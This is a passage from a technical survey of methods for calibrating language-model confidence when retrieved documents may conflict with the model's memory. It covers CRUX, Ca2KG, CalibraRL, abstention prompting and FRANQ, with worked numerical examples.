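The self-guided prompts worked less well for Llama, so Huang and colleagues trained it to reason better about such conflicts. They had the model write an argument for the correct answer after telling it that answer was correct, and an argument for the wrong answer after telling it that one was correct. They then trained it to favour the arguments for correct answers, using direct preference optimization, which makes preferred texts more probable than rejected ones. Its score rose to 62.4%, from 53.5% for the same written reasoning without training. On trivia questions with false documents, accuracy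 rose from 34% to 61%. On questions from ClashEval, where Llama could answer only 19% of the questions on its own, accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%.

These scores measure accuracy, not calibration, and they depend on the test's mix of documents. Under the Bayesian benchmark for switching answers, a model should keep its own answer when that answer is more likely to be right than the source is. Half of the test's documents were false, so the model should keep its answer when its confidence in it is above 0.5. If 95% of the documents were right, the threshold should be about 0.95, and a model with a threshold of 0.5 would reject many useful corrections.

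Later methods build the choice of source into the model's training or procedure. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), for instance, describes fine-tuning in which the supplied text may be correct, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant. But Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed rule can suit every collection of documents. They score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with nothing for abstaining. If a share π of the documents are right, a rule that doesn't use π scores

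π × (score with right documents) + (1 − π) × (score with wrong documents).

In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary prompt scored 55.7 with right documents and −19.1 with wrong ones. It would score 37 if three-quarters of the documents were right and about zero if only a quarter were. A system given π, the share of documents that are right, could do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value of π by relying on documents more when π is higher.

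They also show that disagreement between the document and the model's memory is not enough to tell which is wrong. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the document was wrong, this extra weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367). When the model could answer a question alone but was given a wrong document, it answered incorrectly 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with the ordinary prompt.

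Their own system collects what the model knows as short notes, with a learned confidence for each, and writes an answer that keeps the document's view and the model's view apart. A small classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is true. The user supplies π, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the document:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)],

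where π₀ is the share of right documents in training, 0.25. An answer with a probability of 0.50 has odds of 1. If the user states that 75% of documents are right, the odds become 3/(1/3) = 9, which is a probability of 0.90. The system gives an answer only if its probability is above one half.

This method estimates world confidence. With the true π, its ECE was low on the kind of question it had trained on (0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.05 for Llama), but it transferred less well to ClashEval. There, using Llama and a π of 0.25, Pham Van and Tran found that the stated probability averaged 0.49, while only 18% of the answers were right. Although only 11% of the ClashEval documents in this test were right, Pham Van and Tran attribute the failure mainly to the classifier, which had trained on facts from a database rather than on ordinary passages.

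### Confidence from the change a document makes

CRUX uses the difference between a model's answers with and without a document to estimate confidence. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, describe the following steps:

1. Sample ten answers with the document and ten without it.
2. Group the answers in each set by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all ten agree.
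3. Subtract the entropy with the document from the entropy without it.
4. Put all twenty answers together and measure how similar they are on average.
5. Feed the fall in entropy and the similarity into a small neural network, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose the answers fall into four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when the model has no document, and into two groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 when it has one. The entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.33, so the document has removed most of the uncertainty.

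A small fall is harder to interpret because the model may already have been able to answer without the document, as when the question is which ocean borders Southern California, or it may be uncertain both with and without the document. For example, one passage stated that Normandy exported "fighting horsemen", but the model's answers still varied between armour, horses and knights. The similarity of all twenty answers is high in the first case and low in the second, so it can distinguish them. Without this similarity measure, CRUX's AUROC for Llama-3-8B on educational questions dropped from 0.96 to 0.76.

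CRUX had a higher AUROC than six other measures on all five datasets, for both Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from almost zero to 0.12. But CRUX trains a network on marked answers, which the other measures do not. AUROC also does not measure calibration.

In practice, the network trained by Yuan and colleagues learns whether an answer agrees with the supplied text, rather than whether it is true of the world. They mark answers against reference answers, but the datasets test reading comprehension, and they kept only questions that the text explicitly answers. Some of the texts are stories, including one about a boy who lives in a train car.

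The travel guide example shows why CRUX can't recover the world label by itself. Suppose the model answers 1869 nine times and 1859 once without the guide, and 1859 ten times with it. The entropy falls by 0.33, and the twenty answers split eleven to nine. Suppose a second model wrongly answers 1859 nine times and 1869 once, then reads an accurate history and answers 1869 ten times. The network receives the same two inputs and must give the same confidence, although the first model has picked up an error and the second has corrected one. Yuan and colleagues assume that the context is informative and leave the reliability of sources to future work.

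### Asking the model to suppose that it is wrong

Ca2KG tests whether a model keeps its answer when told to assume that the answer is wrong. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) designed it in *When to Trust* for systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which person directed which film. The model first answers normally. A second prompt tells it to assume that this answer is wrong because the retrieved material is poor, and a third tells it to assume that it used the material improperly. The model answers again after each of these prompts.

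Another prompt merges answers with the same meaning and gives each a probability under each of the three prompts. The final score of an answer is

average probability × (1 − (highest probability − lowest probability)).

The formula is meant to favour answers whose probability is stable. But the published prompt instructs the model to give an answer the same probability in all three cases, equal to its share of the three answers. If the model follows this instruction, the highest and lowest probabilities are equal, so the second factor is always 1 and the score is just that share. For example, if two answers are 1859 and one is 1869, 1859 gets a confidence of 0.67.

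The table gives accuracy and ECE for GPT-3.5 on questions that require one or three steps through the graph. MetaQA has computer-generated questions about films, and WebQSP has real search queries.

| Questions | Ordinary system: accuracy, ECE | Ca2KG without the two challenges: accuracy, ECE | Full Ca2KG: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one step | 55%, 0.43 | 87%, 0.13 | 88%, 0.07 |
| MetaQA, three steps | 18%, 0.82 | 82%, 0.17 | 90%, 0.06 |
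| WebQSP, one step | 34%, 0.65 | 75%, 0.25 | 77%, 0.20 |
| WebQSP, three steps | 3%, 0.91 | 79%, 0.21 | 82%, 0.11 |

Most of the improvement in ECE came before the model faced either challenge. In the middle column, ECE is close to the share of wrong answers, as expected if a lone answer nearly always gets full confidence. It is lower than for the ordinary system because more answers are right, not because the confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. The challenges then reduced ECE further while accuracy rose by one to eight points, and this further reduction is better evidence for the method.

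The labels are reference answers that come from a knowledge graph or link to one. Ren and colleagues did not plant false facts in the retrieved material, so the tests show whether confidence predicts agreement with a mostly accurate database. They challenge the material's quality by prompting the model to choose better parts of the same material, so a model with only the travel guide would find 1859 there again. The vote measures how stable the model's reading is, and it can reveal a false source only if the challenge leads the model to use knowledge from its training.

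### Training confidence with rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model's confidence directly, as in the reward for search agents that kept correct and wrong answers apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, apply a similar idea to models that answer from five Wikipedia passages and may reply "I don't know". Confidence c is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The rewards are

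correct answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × c².

A correct answer scores 0.995 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.755 at 0.3, while a wrong answer scores −1.405 at 0.9 and −1.045 at 0.3. Higher confidence therefore raises the score of a correct answer and lowers the score of a wrong one, which is negative at any confidence.

The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Zhang and colleagues use the numbers of right and wrong attempts to calculate z, the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is 0.5 × (2z − 1). If one of six attempts is right, z is 0.94 and the reward is 0.44. If five of six are right, z is 0.06 and the reward is −0.44.

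Correctness depends on a comparison with reference answers, so CalibraRL trains confidence relative to the world. The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Questions | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.27 |
| TriviaQA | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.24 → 0.17 |
| HotpotQA | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.51 → 0.34 |

The average reduction in ECE is 31%, but these figures cover only the questions the model answered, and training changed which ones it answered. On Natural Questions, the published scores imply that Llama answered 64% of questions when prompted to abstain if unsure, and 39% after training. Correct answers stayed at about 27% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 37% to 12%. Users benefit from fewer wrong answers, but part of the fall in ECE probably comes from dropping questions on which the model had been overconfident. When Zhang and colleagues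 removed the confidence term from the reward, they reported the effect only on accuracy and abstention, so the term's contribution to calibration is unknown.

The passages were ordinary retrieval results, with no planted errors. A model can earn high rewards in this training by learning how often Wikipedia passages lead to correct answers, but the rewards would not prepare it for a less reliable source.

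### Abstention with a misleading passage

A simpler remedy is to tell a model to abstain when it can't answer reliably. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The same questions appeared with four kinds of context, each made up of five passages:

- **Supportive:** every passage contains or supports the answer.
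- **Degraded:** three passages do, and two are on topic but lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

Setiawan made the misleading passages by replacing a name, year or number. In a passage about who sang a certain song, for example, Setiawan changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The model was supposed to answer when given the first two kinds of context and abstain when given the others.

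Three of the five policies relied on prompts alone. The other two added a second pass in which the model answered without any passages. If that answer had a confidence of at least 50 out of 100, one policy abstained whenever it differed from the answer based on the passages. The other used a separate program to check whether any passage contradicted the answer given without passages. The last column of the table covers questions that a model answered correctly under the plain abstention instruction, so the figure for that instruction is zero by definition.

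| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Answerable questions declined, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58% | 92% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain if information is insufficient | 42% | 79% | 0% |
| Same, after reasoning step by step | 38% | 79% | 5% |
| Second pass, comparing answers | 13% | 33% | 50% |
| Second pass, checking for contradiction | 14% | 55% | 31% |

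When the answer was missing, models given the plain abstention instruction answered at most 1% of questions. One misleading passage raised this to between 14% and 74%, depending on the model and dataset. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

Setiawan explains that the prompts ask whether the context is sufficient for an answer, and a misleading passage is sufficient. Written reasoning doesn't help much because it addresses the same question more carefully. The instructions also told the models to use only the supplied context, so repeating the planted name met the context standard. The benchmark counted any answer as a failure, whether it was the planted name or a correct answer from memory. Asking whether the passage was true might have worked better, but these small models knew few of the answers. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of the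 questions used in the misleading condition.

The second pass comes closer to testing the right thing, but disagreement alone doesn't show which answer is wrong. The comparison policy therefore rejected many correct passages that contradicted a mistaken memory, which helps explain why it declined half of the questions the models could answer. When memory and the misleading passage gave the same wrong answer, neither policy provided a reason to abstain. The second pass also changed nothing when a model had no answer of its own, which was the case for Phi-4-mini on 95% of the HotpotQA questions.

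### Reporting two numbers

A system that reports support and truth separately doesn't have to guess which one the user wants. *Knowledization* (2026) argues more generally that a single score can't represent both whether a claim is correct and what supports it.

FRANQ, the method Fadeeva and colleagues propose, calculates both the probability that the context supports a claim and the probability that the claim is true, but outputs only the second. It estimates the three parts of the identity given earlier, in which the probability of truth is an average over supported and unsupported claims. AlignScore supplies the probability of support. For the truth of an unsupported claim in a long answer, FRANQ uses the probability the model gives the same words after the passages are removed from its context. For a supported claim, it uses the probability with the passages in place. Fadeeva and colleagues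 then adjust the two truth estimates separately, using a few hundred claims labeled true or false.

They had to change this method when half of the passages contained planted errors. The model's probability without the passages was again the best estimate of whether a supported answer was true, because only the model's memory could cast doubt on such an answer. They measured how much it helps to withhold the least confident answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than withholding answers at random and 1 is ideal. FRANQ scored 0.48, semantic entropy 0.45 and the support score alone −0.03. So a good estimate of support was no better than chance at finding false answers in that test, and FRANQ had only a small advantage over semantic entropy, an ordinary uncertainty measure.

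Having two numbers can change a decision. Suppose an editor preparing a museum panel about the Suez Canal has only the travel guide. Checking the date elsewhere would cost $10 of her time, and reprinting a wrong panel would cost $200. She should therefore print without checking only if the date is at least 95% likely to be true.

The model assigns a probability of 0.97 to having read the guide correctly. From memory, it assigns 0.70 to 1869, 0.10 to 1859, and 0.20 to all other years combined. The guide is right about 80% of such dates. Half of its errors give the year digging started instead of the year of opening, and the rest are spread over five years. The guide therefore prints 1859 in 0.20 × 0.5 = 10% of cases if the true year is 1869, and in about 2% if it is one of the other years.

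After the model reads "1859", the possible years have these weights:

1859: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080

1869: 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070

other years: 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004.

The probability that the guide's date, 1859, is correct is 0.080/0.154, or 0.52. A 3% chance of misreading, in which case 1859 keeps its earlier probability of 0.10, lowers this to 0.97 × 0.52 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.51. If the guide had printed 1869, the same calculation, with the same kinds of error, would give 0.97.

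| Date in the guide | Supported by the guide | True | Expected cost of printing unchecked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1859 | 97% | 51% | $98 | Check first |
| 1869 | 97% | 97% | about $7 | Print |

The editor would print the panel in both cases if given only the support number, because the two rows would look the same. A colleague who wants to quote the guide accurately and sees only the truth number, 51%, would wonder whether the model had misread the guide. The first row also shows that 1869 remains almost as likely as 1859, so a helpful reply would name both dates.

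### When the text is not enough

The truth estimate in this example depends on the model's memory and the guide's record of accuracy. Suppose instead that the model has never encountered the subject, the page is unsigned, and nothing in its style or content indicates its quality. The page might come from a collection that is right 90% of the time or from one that is right 30% of the time. Any method that uses only the text must give the same confidence in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.30 for one of the collections.

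More samples, further challenges or a better probe can't remove this error, because they all rely on the same text and model. A developer who has checked enough answers could set the confidence to the average accuracy of such pages, but that number would come from the checked answers, not the page.

Results get worse the less a model knows about the subject. *When to Trust Context* (2025) reports that as alterations to a document grew, a model quickly rejected the document if it knew the fact well. When it knew the fact weakly or not at all, it still followed the document more than 70% of the time at the most extreme alterations. Pham Van and Tran tested their system on yes/no questions about housing law. The Qwen model by itself got 60% of them wrong. The system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Setting π to 0.99, which in effect made the system trust the documents,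 raised its score to 8.8.

World confidence in such cases has to come from new information, such as the publisher's record, a second source that didn't copy the first, or a user who knows where the page came from. Without any of these, a system can still report how well the page supports the answer, and state that it has no basis for estimating whether the page is true.
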